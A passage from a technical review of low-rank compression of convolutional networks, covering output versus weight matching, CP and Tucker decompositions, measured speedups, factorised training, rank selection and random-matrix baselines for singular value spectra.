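At these ranks the whole network ran 4.5 times faster and its accuracy fell to 90.3%, a loss the abstract describes as less than 1%. A milder version ran 2.5 times faster with no loss.

They left the first layer unchanged because separable filters approximated it badly. This is consistent with the colour result of Denton and colleagues, which concerns how each filter combines colours. A diagonal edge filter can have a single colour direction and still be far from separable as a pattern of pixels.

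### Matching a layer's outputs instead of its weights

The approximations described so far mostly minimise the error in the weights. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried minimising the error in the layer's outputs on training images, which they call data reconstruction. In principle this should be better, because a layer's inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

Suppose that W multiplies its first input by 2 and its second input by 1, and that the inputs vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Truncating W to rank 1 keeps the larger weight and drops the other, which gives an average squared error of 1 in the output. Keeping the smaller weight instead gives an output error of 2² × 0.1² = 0.04, which is 25 times smaller, even though the error in the weights is larger.

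The general solution is almost as simple. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. The average squared output error of a replacement matrix B is then

‖(W − B)Σ^(1/2)‖²

in the Frobenius norm. By the theorem of Eckart and Young, the best choice makes BΣ^(1/2) the rank-k truncation of WΣ^(1/2). If the columns of U are the k directions in which the outputs Wx are largest on average, that truncation is UUᵀWΣ^(1/2), so B = UUᵀW. The recipe is therefore to run some images through the layer, find the main directions of its outputs and project W onto them. Truncation methods for current vision transformers still weight the error by the data.

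Jaderberg and colleagues implemented output matching by using gradient descent to train the replacement layer to reproduce the original layer's outputs. At the same speedup, output matching gave lower output errors than weight matching, and generally better accuracy when they optimised both layers jointly.

However, output matching also tended to give lower errors when random Gaussian noise was fed through the approximated layers. For noise spread equally over all directions, the average output error is the same as the error in the weights, so the best weight match should have given the lowest error. The weight matching had therefore probably not found the best match. It used a gradient search, although for Scheme 2 a truncated singular value decomposition of the folded matrix would have given the best match exactly. Some of the reported advantage of output matching may come from this weakness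 in the weight matching.

In *Efficient and Accurate Approximations of Nonlinear Convolutional Networks*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2014) subtracted the average output and then computed the direct solution from 3,000 images. In a network with seven convolution layers, they found that the layers' outputs varied mostly in relatively few directions. In the second layer, 128 of the 256 directions held more than 99.9% of the variance, and in the seventh, 256 of 512 held more than 95%. They attribute this to correlations in both the weights and the inputs, so the result doesn't measure the rank of the weights alone.

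They then took the nonlinearity into account. If the correct value before ReLU is −5 and the approximation gives −1, both become zero and the error disappears. Linear output matching would still spend part of its limited rank on correcting it. More than 60% of the outputs were zero in every layer after the first, and 95% in the seventh. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimised

Σᵢ ‖r(yᵢ) − r(Myᵢ + b)‖²

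where yᵢ is the original output for sample i before ReLU, r is ReLU, M is a matrix of limited rank and b is a new offset. This has no direct solution, so they introduced an adjustable target zᵢ for each sample and alternated between two steps. In one they fitted M and b to the current targets, which is a linear problem with a known solution. In the other they moved each target to balance two errors, its distance from the fitted output and the difference it makes after ReLU. This gave consistently lower error than the linear solution when they approximated one layer at a time.

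In deep networks, each approximated layer also passes its errors to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximated the layers in order, fitting each one to reproduce the original layer's outputs from the slightly wrong inputs it would receive. With three layers approximated at a fourfold speedup, the error rate was more than a percentage point lower than without this correction.

*Accelerating Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Classification and Detection* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to all but the first of VGG-16's 13 convolution layers, and also split the filters into vertical and horizontal ones as in Scheme 2. The original network's top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, was 10.1%.

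| Added top-5 error on VGG-16 | 3× fewer operations | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 2 with weight matching | 2.3 | 9.7 | 29.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Output matching explains only part of the gap between the top two rows. The better method also combined two kinds of factorisation, so each could be milder. Without the vertical and horizontal filters, it added 3.8 points of error at a 4× speedup. That version still chose a separate rank for each layer. When every layer had the same speedup instead, it added 6.4 points.

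Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the weight-matching version of Scheme 2 because they could not get the output-matching version to work well on ImageNet. Its training was sensitive to the learning rate and the starting weights. Others had more success with output matching on one layer of AlexNet, so the difficulty probably came from the training procedure rather than the idea itself.

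Schuurmans, Batselier and Kooij (2023), in *How Informative is the Approximation Error from Tensor Decomposition*, compressed convolution layers with several methods and at several levels, always by matching the weights. They then tested how well error in the weights and error in the outputs predicted the ranking of the compressed networks by accuracy. Error in the weights was a useful guide at high compression, and error in the outputs was not significantly better. The experiments used two small-image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They tested output error only as a way to choose between approximations, and did not include approximations that minimise it.

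### CP decomposition and its instability

A convolution kernel has four indices, and folding it into a matrix ignores part of its structure. Lebedev, Ganin and colleagues (2014), in *Speeding-up Convolutional Neural Networks Using Fine-tuned CP-Decomposition*, separated all four. CP decomposition (short for canonical polyadic) writes the kernel as a sum of R products of four vectors:

K(i, j, s, t) ≈ Σᵣ A(i, r) B(j, r) C(s, r) D(t, r)

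Here i and j are the pixel positions, and s and t the input and output channels. The layer becomes four small convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution mixes the S input channels into R maps, a vertical and a horizontal filter act on each map separately, and another 1 × 1 convolution mixes the R maps into T output channels. The cost at each position falls from STd² to

R(S + 2d + T)

which for the same rank is almost d times less than Scheme 2, since d is usually much smaller than the number of channels.

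Setting R = 64 in the second and third layers of the character network made the whole network 8.5 times faster and lowered accuracy by about one point, to 90.2%. Lebedev and colleagues also report that accuracy didn't suffer even when the low-rank approximation of the third layer's kernel had a relative error of 78%. Such an approximation captures only about 39% of the kernel's squared size (1 − 0.78²), so the kernel was not close to low rank in the usual sense.

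AlexNet needed higher ranks. In its second convolution layer, R = 200 gave a 3.6-fold speedup and lost about half a point of accuracy, while R = 140 gave a 4.5-fold speedup and lost about one point. Lebedev and colleagues report that Scheme 2 with output matching gave a 6.6-fold speedup in the same layer for a similar loss.

CP decomposition is also hard to compute. Finding one of a given rank is NP-hard, as *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024) notes. For a matrix, truncation gives the best approximation, and removing the largest component lowers the rank by one. Neither holds for arrays with more indices, where subtracting the best single product can even raise the rank. The step-by-step subtraction used by Denton and colleagues therefore often gives poor results. On AlexNet's second layer at R = 140, it lowered accuracy by 65 points before fine-tuning, while fitting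 all the components together lowered it by 3.2.

Sometimes no best approximation exists at all. Take two independent vectors a and b and the three-index array

a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a

where ⊗ multiplies vectors into an array. This array has rank 3. But the difference

n(a + b/n)⊗(a + b/n)⊗(a + b/n) − n a⊗a⊗a

has rank 2 and comes as close to it as one likes when n grows. The two components become ever larger and nearly cancel, and the fitting program never reaches a final answer.

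The same thing happens with real kernels. *Stable Low-rank Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) shows it in one of the last layers of an 18-layer ResNet, and links it to problems with fine-tuning. When huge components cancel, a small change to one of them changes the layer a lot. Lebedev and colleagues saw gradients explode in the inserted layers, and had to use a low learning rate or freeze some of those layers. They suspected that this instability was also why they could not refine their AlexNet layer by output matching.

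Later methods got around this problem. *CP-decomposition with Tensor Power Method for Convolutional Neural Networks Compression* (2017) used repeated fine-tuning to reduce the number of weights in all of AlexNet 6.98-fold. The stable method of 2020 also worked on ResNet-50, with 2.5- to 2.6-fold reductions.

### Tucker decomposition with automatic ranks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Compression of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided the instability by leaving the pixel positions alone and reducing only the channels. Their version of Tucker decomposition is

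K(i, j, s, t) ≈ Σₚ Σ_q G(i, j, p, q) U(s, p) V(t, q)

with p running up to R₃ and q up to R₄. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces the S input channels to R₃, a d × d convolution with the small kernel G turns these into R₄ channels, and another 1 × 1 convolution expands them to the T output channels. The layer has SR₃ + d²R₃R₄ + TR₄ weights.

The method needs two ranks for every layer. To avoid trying out many combinations, Kim and colleagues rearranged the kernel into a matrix in two ways, one with a row per input channel and the other with a row per output channel. They then applied variational Bayesian matrix factorisation to each matrix. This statistical method treats a matrix as a low-rank signal plus random noise and estimates the rank of the signal. For one VGG-16 layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the estimated ranks were 178 and 163, which reduced the number of weights 5.4-fold,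 from 2.36 million to 436,000.

They approximated all the chosen layers at once and then fine-tuned the whole network. AlexNet lost more than 50 points of accuracy before fine-tuning, so the parts that the statistical method had classed as noise clearly contributed to its accuracy. Most of the lost accuracy returned within one pass through the training images, but full recovery took more than ten.

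### What fine-tuning contributes

After fine-tuning, the choice between matching weights and matching outputs mattered much less. Kim and colleagues matched only weights, and their VGG-16 reached a top-5 accuracy of 89.4% with 4.93 times fewer operations. Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate method that matched outputs, followed by a short fine-tuning run, and reached 89.6% with 4 times fewer operations and 88.9% with 5 times fewer. Output matching is most valuable when there is little time or data for further training.

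Fine-tuning also makes these results weaker evidence about the original weights. If a network loses 50 points of accuracy after truncation and then recovers with fine-tuning, its original weights were not close enough to low rank for truncation alone to work at that rank. The recovery shows that a good low-rank network exists and that training can reach it from the truncated one. The networks that Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune are better evidence that the original weights were redundant, though their method also exploits correlated inputs.

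Factorised networks did better when their weights were derived from a trained network than when they started from random weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with the same factorised layers from random weights for 100 passes through ImageNet, and its top-5 error was 16.9%. The version they derived from a trained network had an error of 14.1% without any fine-tuning. In the character network, Lebedev and colleagues tried random starting weights for one factorised layer at R = 64 and lost 7.6 points after fine-tuning, compared with 0.1 when they started from the decomposition. Kim and colleagues could not train their compressed design from random weights, but they tried only one kind of random initialisation. All of these comparisons used the training methods of the time, so they don't show that small factorised networks are inherently hard to train.

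### Why the networks ran slower than the counts predicted

Most of the reductions above are counts of multiplications. Kim and colleagues also timed their networks on a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone and on a desktop graphics processor (GPU), the Titan X:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy lost | Reduction in weights | Reduction in operations | Speedup on phone | Speedup on desktop GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
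| AlexNet | 1.70 | 5.46× | 2.67× | 2.72× | 1.81× |
| VGG-S | 0.55 | 7.40× | 4.80× | 3.68× | 2.01× |
| GoogLeNet | 0.24 | 1.28× | 2.06× | 1.42× | 1.23× |
| VGG-16 | 0.50 | 1.09× | 4.93× | 3.34× | 2.33× |

Whole networks speed up less than their compressed layers partly because the unchanged layers still take as long as before. In the character network of Jaderberg and colleagues, the unchanged layers took 9% of the time, so the whole network could run at most about 11 times faster. With 10.1 and 17.5 times fewer multiplications in the other two layers, the best possible speedup was about 6, and they measured 4.5. Their multiplication counts also assume an image much wider than the filters, and a 24-pixel patch is too small for that to hold.

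The 1 × 1 convolutions are also inefficient. A processor spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, and a 1 × 1 convolution reuses each number much less than a 3 × 3 convolution does. In one compressed AlexNet layer, the two 1 × 1 convolutions accounted for a little under half of the multiplications but 56% of the running time on the phone. The first layer of GoogLeNet, a network that already relied heavily on 1 × 1 convolutions, became slower after compression even though it had half as many operations.

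The speedup was smaller on GPUs because they get their speed from doing many operations at once, and a chain of small layers has fewer operations that can run in parallel. When Zhang and colleagues cut the operations in VGG-16's convolution layers fourfold, they measured a speedup of 3.8 times on a CPU and about 3 times on a GPU. They attributed part of the gap to standard software routines, which were not optimised for such narrow filters.

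Of the two schemes that Jaderberg and colleagues proposed, Scheme 1 reproduced the layer's outputs more accurately for a given reduction in multiplications, but Scheme 2 ran faster in practice for the same error. The ranking reversed because the convolution routine they used was built to sum over all input channels in one call, and Scheme 1 needs a separate convolution for each channel.

Fully connected layers were the exception because the network uses each of their weights only once per image. Most of their running time goes into loading weights, and compression leaves fewer to load. AlexNet's second fully connected layer had 6.8 times fewer operations after compression and ran 7.6 times faster on the phone.

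## Training in low-rank form and choosing each layer's rank (2015 to 2022)

From 2015, several groups made low rank part of training. Truncating a finished network keeps only what it has already learned, whereas a network trained under a rank restriction can adapt to it. Factorised layers also save memory and computation during training. Some groups stored each layer as a product of factors from the start, and others kept full matrices and added a penalty that pushes singular values towards zero.

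### Factorised convolutions from random weights

Tai, Xiao and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional neural networks with low-rank regularization*, used the vertical and horizontal filters of Scheme 2. They computed the best match to a trained layer's weights by truncation, which took under a second for most networks of the time. They then trained the same pairs of layers from random weights.

Splitting every convolution in two makes a network deeper, and gradients in deep networks tend to explode or vanish. Tai and colleagues addressed this with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's outputs to a standard mean and spread over the current batch. This let them train factorised networks of more than 30 layers.

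| Network on CIFAR-10 | Error, ordinary | Error, factorised | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolution layers | 12.62% | 13.10% | 2.9× |
| The same with dropout | 12.29% | 11.41% | 2.9× |
| Network in Network | 8.19% | 6.98% | 1.5× |

Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Network in Network is a design with 1 × 1 convolutions between the larger ones. Tai and colleagues write that the factorised versions were always better, but the top row is an exception.

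Some layers needed only a very low rank. The second layer of the three-convolution network folds into a 960 × 640 matrix. At rank 8 it had 47.5 times fewer weights, and the network's accuracy stayed within 0.02 points of the ordinary network's. Accuracy fell by 2.25 points when the third layer, a 640 × 1,280 matrix, had rank 8, but did not fall when it had rank 16.

On ImageNet, they mostly truncated trained networks and fine-tuned them. They trained only AlexNet from random weights as well:

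| Network on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy, original | Top-5 accuracy, factorised | Reduction in convolution weights | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, truncated | 80.03% | 79.66% | 5.00× | 1.82× |
| AlexNet, from random weights | 80.03% | 80.56% | 4.94× | 1.09× |
| VGG-16, truncated | 90.60% | 90.31% | 2.75× | 2.05× |
| GoogLeNet, truncated | 92.21% | 91.79% | 2.84× | 1.20× |

The low-rank AlexNet trained from random weights beat the original, but only the low-rank version had batch normalisation, so the gain may not come from low rank at all. Batch normalisation also cancelled most of the speedup.

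Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Training CNNs with Low-Rank Filters for Efficient Image Classification*, restricted the shape of the filters. Half of a layer's filters are 1 × 3 and the other half are 3 × 1, and the next layer learns to combine them. Adding a horizontal and a vertical filter gives a cross, which has rank 2 as a matrix.

These mixed layers train badly from the usual random weights. Ioannou and colleagues worked out the spread that keeps gradients at the same size from layer to layer, which is a standard deviation of

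√(2 / Σᵢ wᵢhᵢdᵢ)

where group i has dᵢ filters of wᵢ × hᵢ pixels. A layer with 128 filters of each shape has a sum of 768, so its weights should start with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

| VGG-11 variant on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy | Multiplications (billions) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2% | 7.61 | 132.9 |
| With global pooling | 88.7% | 7.51 | 32.2 |
| Pooling, horizontal then vertical filters | 87.9% | 6.53 | 29.7 |
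| Pooling, both shapes side by side | 88.0% | 2.52 | 26.1 |
| The same with twice as many filters | 88.9% | 3.14 | 31.3 |

The abstract reports comparable accuracy with 24% of the original network's weights. Nearly all of that reduction comes from global pooling, which shrinks the input to the fully connected layers. The filters themselves reduced computation, by about 58% in the last row compared with the pooled network.

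Like smoothness or shared colours, these filter shapes do not by themselves lower the rank of the reshaped weight matrix.

### Shrinking singular values during training

Both studies had to fix the number or shape of the filters in advance. Alvarez and Salzmann (2017), in *Compression-aware Training of Deep Networks*, let training find the ranks. They kept full matrices and added a penalty to the loss:

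τ(‖W₁‖* + ‖W₂‖* + …)

Here ‖W‖*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of W's singular values, and τ sets the penalty's strength. Penalising the rank directly would be NP-hard. Rigamonti and colleagues had already used the nuclear norm on single filters, whereas Alvarez and Salzmann applied it to each layer's whole reshaped matrix.

Their procedure alternates between one pass through the training images on the ordinary loss and one correction to each matrix. The correction looks for a matrix Z close to the current W with a small nuclear norm, by minimising

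‖Z − W‖² / (2ρ) + τ‖Z‖*

where ρ is the learning rate and the first norm is the Frobenius norm. The solution keeps W's singular directions, so each singular value s of Z can be found separately. Setting the derivative (s − σ)/ρ + τ to zero gives s = σ − ρτ, and where this is negative the best choice is zero. The whole correction is therefore

σᵢ → max(σᵢ − ρτ, 0)

which is known as soft-thresholding. With their initial learning rate of 0.1 and τ = 10, the threshold is 1, so singular values of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would become 7, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Unlike weight decay, which would leave the rank at 6, soft-thresholding takes the same amount off each value, so the small ones disappear.

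| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7% | none |
| Ordinary training, then truncation | practically the same | 4% |
| Nuclear-norm penalty, then truncation | 75.0% | 20.6% |
| The same plus a penalty on whole units | 75.2% | 27% |

The gap between 4% and 20.6% shows that the penalty changed the weights a great deal. The 4% is limited evidence about ordinary training because Alvarez and Salzmann truncated cautiously, keeping enough directions to hold 90% of the sum of the singular values. In the six-value example, this takes four directions, although two hold over 90% of the squared size. They had also already split every filter into a vertical and a horizontal part, which removes some redundancy.

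A test on character images has the same problem. Truncation reduced an ordinarily trained network from 3.7 million weights to only 3.6 million, and reduced one trained with the penalty to 0.73 million, with slightly better accuracy. Jaderberg and colleagues had compressed an ordinarily trained character-recognition network much further by accepting a small loss of accuracy.

With moderate penalties, the singular values that reached zero mostly corresponded to units whose weights had all gone to zero. In those cases the penalty had narrowed the layer, which is a simpler kind of compression than finding a few directions shared by many active units. Factorising the penalised networks did not speed them up significantly on a GPU. Keeping every nonzero singular value made them slower, because many layers were still above their break-even rank.

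On the character images, removing the dead units after 15 passes through the training data and continuing with the smaller network cut training time from 1.69 hours to 0.77. Accuracy rose by two points.

### Choosing the ranks

A penalty with the same strength for every layer does not account for differences in storage and computation between layers. A rank of 100 takes more storage in a wide layer than in a narrow one, and more computation in a layer that processes many image positions. But trying every combination of ranks is infeasible, because ten layers with 512 possible ranks each allow about 10²⁷ combinations.

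Idelbayev and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Low-Rank Compression of Neural Nets*, treat the ranks as unknowns to be optimised along with the weights. As they set out the problem in *A flexible, extensible software framework for model compression* (2020), the aim is to minimise

loss(W₁, W₂, …) + λ(C₁(r₁) + C₂(r₂) + …)

where rₗ is the rank of layer l, Cₗ is its cost in storage or operations, and λ is the price of one unit of cost. The user chooses λ, and the ranks follow.

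Gradient descent cannot optimize whole-number ranks, so the method gives each layer a second matrix Θ, which must be low rank, and ties it to the layer's weight matrix W with a penalty (μ/2)‖W − Θ‖². The algorithm alternates between two steps. The learning step trains W on the images as usual, with the penalty pulling it towards Θ. The compression step chooses the best Θ and its rank for the current W, without using any images. After each round, μ grows by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, until W and Θ coincide.

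The compression step splits into a separate problem for each layer. For any given rank r, the best Θ is the truncation of W, and its squared error is the sum of the squared singular values it drops. For an m × n layer, the cost of storing r directions is (m + n)r, so the step has to minimise

λ(m + n)r + (μ/2)(σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …)

Keeping one more direction adds λ(m + n) to this total and removes (μ/2)σᵣ₊₁². Since the singular values are in decreasing order, the best rank keeps exactly the directions with

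σᵢ² > 2λ(m + n)/μ

In a 512 × 512 layer, each direction requires 1,024 stored numbers. If σᵢ = 4/√i and λ/μ = 0.0001, the threshold for σᵢ² is 0.2048. The 78th squared singular value is 0.2051 and the 79th is 0.2025, so the layer gets rank 78. This reduces the number of weights from 262,144 to 79,872, and Θ retains about 72% of W's squared Frobenius norm.

Doubling μ halves the threshold, so an unchanged W would get rank 156. But by then the learning step has pulled the dropped directions towards zero. A direction comes back only if the classification loss counteracts this pull enough to keep its singular value above the falling threshold.

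The rule also needs a correction for layers that are not worth factorising. A 512 × 512 layer never needs more than 262,144 stored numbers, because a program can store it whole. Divided by μ, the total for rank 78 is 23.0, against 26.2 for the whole matrix, so factorising is better. With μ doubled and W unchanged, the total is 17.5 for rank 156 and 13.1 for the whole matrix, so the layer should be left whole. Idelbayev and Carreira-Perpiñán find the best rank by trying every one, and such a search can also include the option of storing the layer whole.

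If the penalty measures operations instead of storage, each direction of a convolution layer adds (m + n) multiplications at every image position. A layer that covers four times as many positions has a threshold four times higher for the squared singular values, so its singular values must be twice as large to be kept. The same λ therefore produces different ranks depending on whether the user wants a small network or a fast one.

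Idelbayev and Carreira-Perpiñán report that the method could make a VGG network faster than a ResNet with nearly the same error. In a small test on handwritten digits, the error of a network with layers of 300, 100 and 10 units fell from 2.13% to 1.90% after rank selection. Compression takes about as long as training the original network.

They later extended the scheme to a sum of two low-rank matrices in *Neural Network Compression via Additive Combination of Reshaped, Low-rank Matrices*. If the two parts are low rank under different foldings of the same weights, their sum can have high rank under both. Adding matrices of rank r₁ and r₂ under the same folding gains nothing, because the sum is a matrix of rank at most r₁ + r₂.

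### Why factorised training lagged, and two repairs

Denil and colleagues' experiment with two learned factors had shown that factorised layers could train badly, and by 2020 many researchers considered low rank uncompetitive for training small networks. Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, attributed the poor results to the training settings. Engineers had tuned starting weights and weight decay for ordinary layers, then used the same settings for the factors U and V, where those settings have a different effect.

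Their fix for the starting weights, spectral initialisation, draws a full random matrix W in the usual way, truncates it to rank k and splits the result into two factors, each with the square roots of the remaining singular values. The product has the same largest singular value as W, so signals neither grow nor shrink unexpectedly as they pass through the layers. At least at the start of training, this also removes the ambiguity Denil and colleagues had suspected, because the two factors have equal magnitude.

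Weight decay is a subtler matter. Applied to the factors, it penalises ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), where UVᵀ is the layer's weight matrix. Consider a single direction with singular value s, stored as a product of two numbers a and b. Among all pairs with ab = s, the penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a = b = √s, and it then equals s. Over all directions, the smallest possible penalty is therefore the sum of the singular values:

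½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) ≥ ‖UVᵀ‖*

Ordinary weight decay on the factors U and V acts like the nuclear-norm penalty that Alvarez and Salzmann had added deliberately, because it penalises ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), whose minimum over all factorisations of a matrix is that matrix's nuclear norm. In a factorised 20-layer ResNet, Khodak and colleagues found that this penalty stayed almost equal to the nuclear norm of UVᵀ throughout training. LoRITa, a later compression method, uses this effect. Khodak and colleagues proposed Frobenius decay as an alternative, which penalises ½‖UVᵀ‖², as weight decay does for an ordinary matrix.

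They compared the repairs on networks with almost the same number of weights:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | ResNet-32, 10% of weights | ResNet-32, 5% | ResNet-32, 2% | VGG-19, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, usual recipe | 93.59% | 92.45% | 87.95% | 90.71% |
| Spectral initialisation | 92.52% | 91.72% | 87.36% | 90.99% |
| Frobenius decay | 92.92% | 89.44% | 83.05% | 91.57% |
| Both | 94.34% | 92.90% | 87.97% | 91.58% |

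The full networks reached accuracies of 94.49% (ResNet-32, with doubled width and 7.5 million weights) and 93.75% (VGG-19, with 20 million weights). With both repairs, the factorised ResNet nearly matched the full network at a tenth of its size. At 2% of the size, the repairs made no difference, and VGG-19 stayed more than two points behind. Each repair on its own made the ResNet worse, and Khodak and colleagues do not explain why.

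The results were clearer on a larger network, a WideResNet with 36.5 million weights and an error of 3.21%. Factorised to 2.4 million weights, it had an error of 5.31% with the usual recipe and 3.86% with both repairs. Frobenius decay alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

Frobenius decay seems to work through its effect on the size of the training steps. Batch normalisation cancels the overall scale of a layer's weights W, so only their direction matters. Each step turns that direction by an amount proportional to η/‖W‖², where η is the learning rate, so learning slows as W grows. Khodak and colleagues tested this explanation by training without any decay but rescaling each normalised layer after every step to the norm it had in the run with Frobenius decay. Training loss and test accuracy were almost the same as in that run throughout training.

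Another of their experiments separates the effect of factorisation from the effect of limiting the rank. They trained a 56-layer ResNet with each layer stored as a product of factors large enough to allow full rank, then multiplied the factors together after training. On CIFAR-10, the factorised network reached 92.95% accuracy with ordinary weight decay and 94.13% with Frobenius decay, compared with 93.15% for the unfactorised network. Factorisation can therefore lower or raise accuracy even when it doesn't restrict the rank.

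### Starting from full rank, or returning to low rank repeatedly

A simpler fix is to delay the factorisation. In *Pufferfish*, Wang, Agarwal and Papailiopoulos (2021) train the ordinary network for about a tenth of the planned passes through the data, truncate its layers to low rank, and train the factors for the remaining passes. They also leave some layers unfactorised. Training from random weights with every layer except the first and last factorised to a quarter of full rank had reduced accuracy, especially on ImageNet.

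Reducing a 3 × 3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels to a quarter of full rank cuts its weights from 2.36 million to 655,000. Like Denil and colleagues in 2013, Wang and colleagues wanted fewer weights so that machines would have less data to send each other during training. Wang's group also measured the benefit, and found that training was up to 1.64 times faster than with a standard distributed setup, with no loss of accuracy.

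*Compact Model Training by Low-Rank Projection with Energy Transfer* (2022) describes LRPET, which keeps full matrices throughout training and truncates them at the end of every pass through the data. Between truncations, training can move the weights in any direction, so the subspace that survives can change. Truncation reduces the matrix's energy, the sum of its squared singular values, and LRPET scales up the remaining singular values to restore it. If truncation leaves 8 and 4 out of the six values in the earlier example, they become about 8.27 and 4.14.

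LRPET also corrects the batch normalisation layers after each truncation, since their stored statistics no longer fit the changed weights. In two ablation tests, this correction alone raised accuracy from 92.68% to 92.83% and from 92.77% to 92.80%, so repeated truncation accounted for most of LRPET's benefit. In a comparison of training strategies, the factorised network trained from random weights performed worst.

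In *Learning Low-Rank Deep Neural Networks*, Yang and colleagues (2020) instead store a layer as its singular value decomposition throughout training. One penalty keeps the singular vectors orthogonal, and another pushes singular values towards zero so that they can be removed at the end.

*Low-rank lottery tickets* (2022) treats training as continuous motion within the set of low-rank matrices, described by a differential equation. Each layer has the form USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and S is a small k × k matrix. An ordinary gradient step would take the weights out of the low-rank set, so the method follows only the part of the gradient that stays within it.

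Solving the equations for U, S and V directly is unstable, because those for U and V contain the inverse of S. If the smallest retained singular value is 0.01, the inverse multiplies part of the change in U and V by 100. Numerical methods developed by Ceruti, Kusch and Lubich avoid the inverse by updating the products US and VSᵀ, extracting new perpendicular directions from them, and only then updating S. To adapt the rank, the program temporarily adds the new directions to the old ones, updates the larger S, and drops the singular values below a tolerance, so the rank can rise or fall during training.

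### Whether ordinary training finds these solutions

The success of factorised networks, like the 2013 study, does not show what rank the weights would reach if training did not constrain it. The nuclear-norm results do not show this either, because the penalty caused the low rank.

Even with standard settings, factorised training is a poor model of ordinary training. An inequality from Khodak and colleagues shows that weight decay on the factors favours a small sum of singular values, while weight decay on the full matrix only favours a small sum of their squares. This difference may be the cause when a factorised layer ends up with a rank well below its limit.

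Several of these studies started from the view that ordinarily trained weights are not low rank enough. Alvarez and Salzmann point out that standard training does not guarantee many near-zero singular values, and *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that an ordinarily trained network is unlikely to keep its performance at small ranks. Pufferfish provides weak evidence for the opposite view. Truncating an ordinary network after a tenth of its training gives a much better starting point than random factors, so the largest singular directions must already hold something useful. The evidence is weak because the remaining nine tenths of the training take place with the rank restricted.

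A network can also be made smaller by fixing most of its weights at zero instead of factorising its matrices. With a tenth of its weights, VGG-19 reached 91.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a factorised network with both repairs, and 93.77% with full-size matrices whose nonzero weights followed a fixed random pattern. With 2% of its weights, it reached 83.27% and 92.45% respectively. Such sparse matrices can have high rank, so a network may have far more weights than it needs without having much low-rank structure.

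## How low the rank of trained weights is when measured (2017 to 2026)

The direct test of whether ordinary training produces low-rank weights is to train a network normally and compute the singular values of its weight matrices. These values mean little without a baseline, because training starts from random matrices, whose singular values also decay.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Take an m × n matrix, with m ≥ n, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, nearly all of its singular values lie between

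a = s(√m − √n) and b = s(√m + √n)

and their density at a value x between these limits is

p(x) = √((b² − x²)(x² − a²)) / (π s² n x)

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a square matrix, a is zero and the curve is a quarter circle (or a quarter ellipse, depending on the scale). Before any training, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with s = 1/64 has singular values from 2 down to almost 0, while a 3,072 × 768 matrix with s = 1/√3,072 has a much flatter spectrum, from 1.5 down to 0.5.

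Integrating the law gives a baseline for each measure of rank:

| Random matrix, as a share of full rank | Square | Four times as tall as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 25% | 44% |
| Effective rank | 81% | 97% |
| Directions that hold 90% of the squared size | 51% | 76% |
| Directions that hold 99.99% of the squared size | 95% | almost 100% |

Falling singular values are therefore not evidence of learning. Finding 90% of a square matrix's squared size in half of its directions is also unremarkable, though the same figure would be a clear sign of structure in a tall matrix. A singular value well above b is also a clear sign of structure, because the largest singular value of a large random matrix stays very close to b.

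### Heavy tails in AlexNet, VGG and later networks

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the fully connected layers of many trained networks with this law. In small or old networks, they found a random-looking bulk of squared singular values plus a few large outliers. When they retrained LeNet-5, a 1990s digit classifier, most of the squared singular values of one 2,450 × 500 weight matrix followed the law, and the largest was about seven times the upper edge of the bulk.

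In one 512 × 512 layer of a small fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the stable rank halved because the largest squared singular value roughly doubled while the sum of all the squared singular values barely changed. The halving reflects a change in very few directions, since an entropy computed from the squared singular values fell only from about 0.92 to 0.91 of its maximum, or from roughly 311 to 292 effective directions.

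The larger networks had no clear edge between bulk and outliers. Their spectra had heavy tails, with the density of the squared singular values λ falling off roughly as λ^(−α). A smaller α means the largest values dominate more.

| Network | Fully connected layer | Size | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First | 4,096 × 9,216 | 2.29 |
| AlexNet | Second | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2.25 |
| AlexNet | Label layer | 1,000 × 4,096 | 3.02 |
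| VGG-16 | First | 4,096 × 25,088 | 2.30 |
| VGG-16 | Second | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2.18 |
| VGG-16 | Label layer | 1,000 × 4,096 | 2.09 |
| DenseNet-161 | Label layer | 1,000 × 2,208 | 3.45 |
| ResNet-50 | Label layer | 1,000 × 2,048 | 3.54 |

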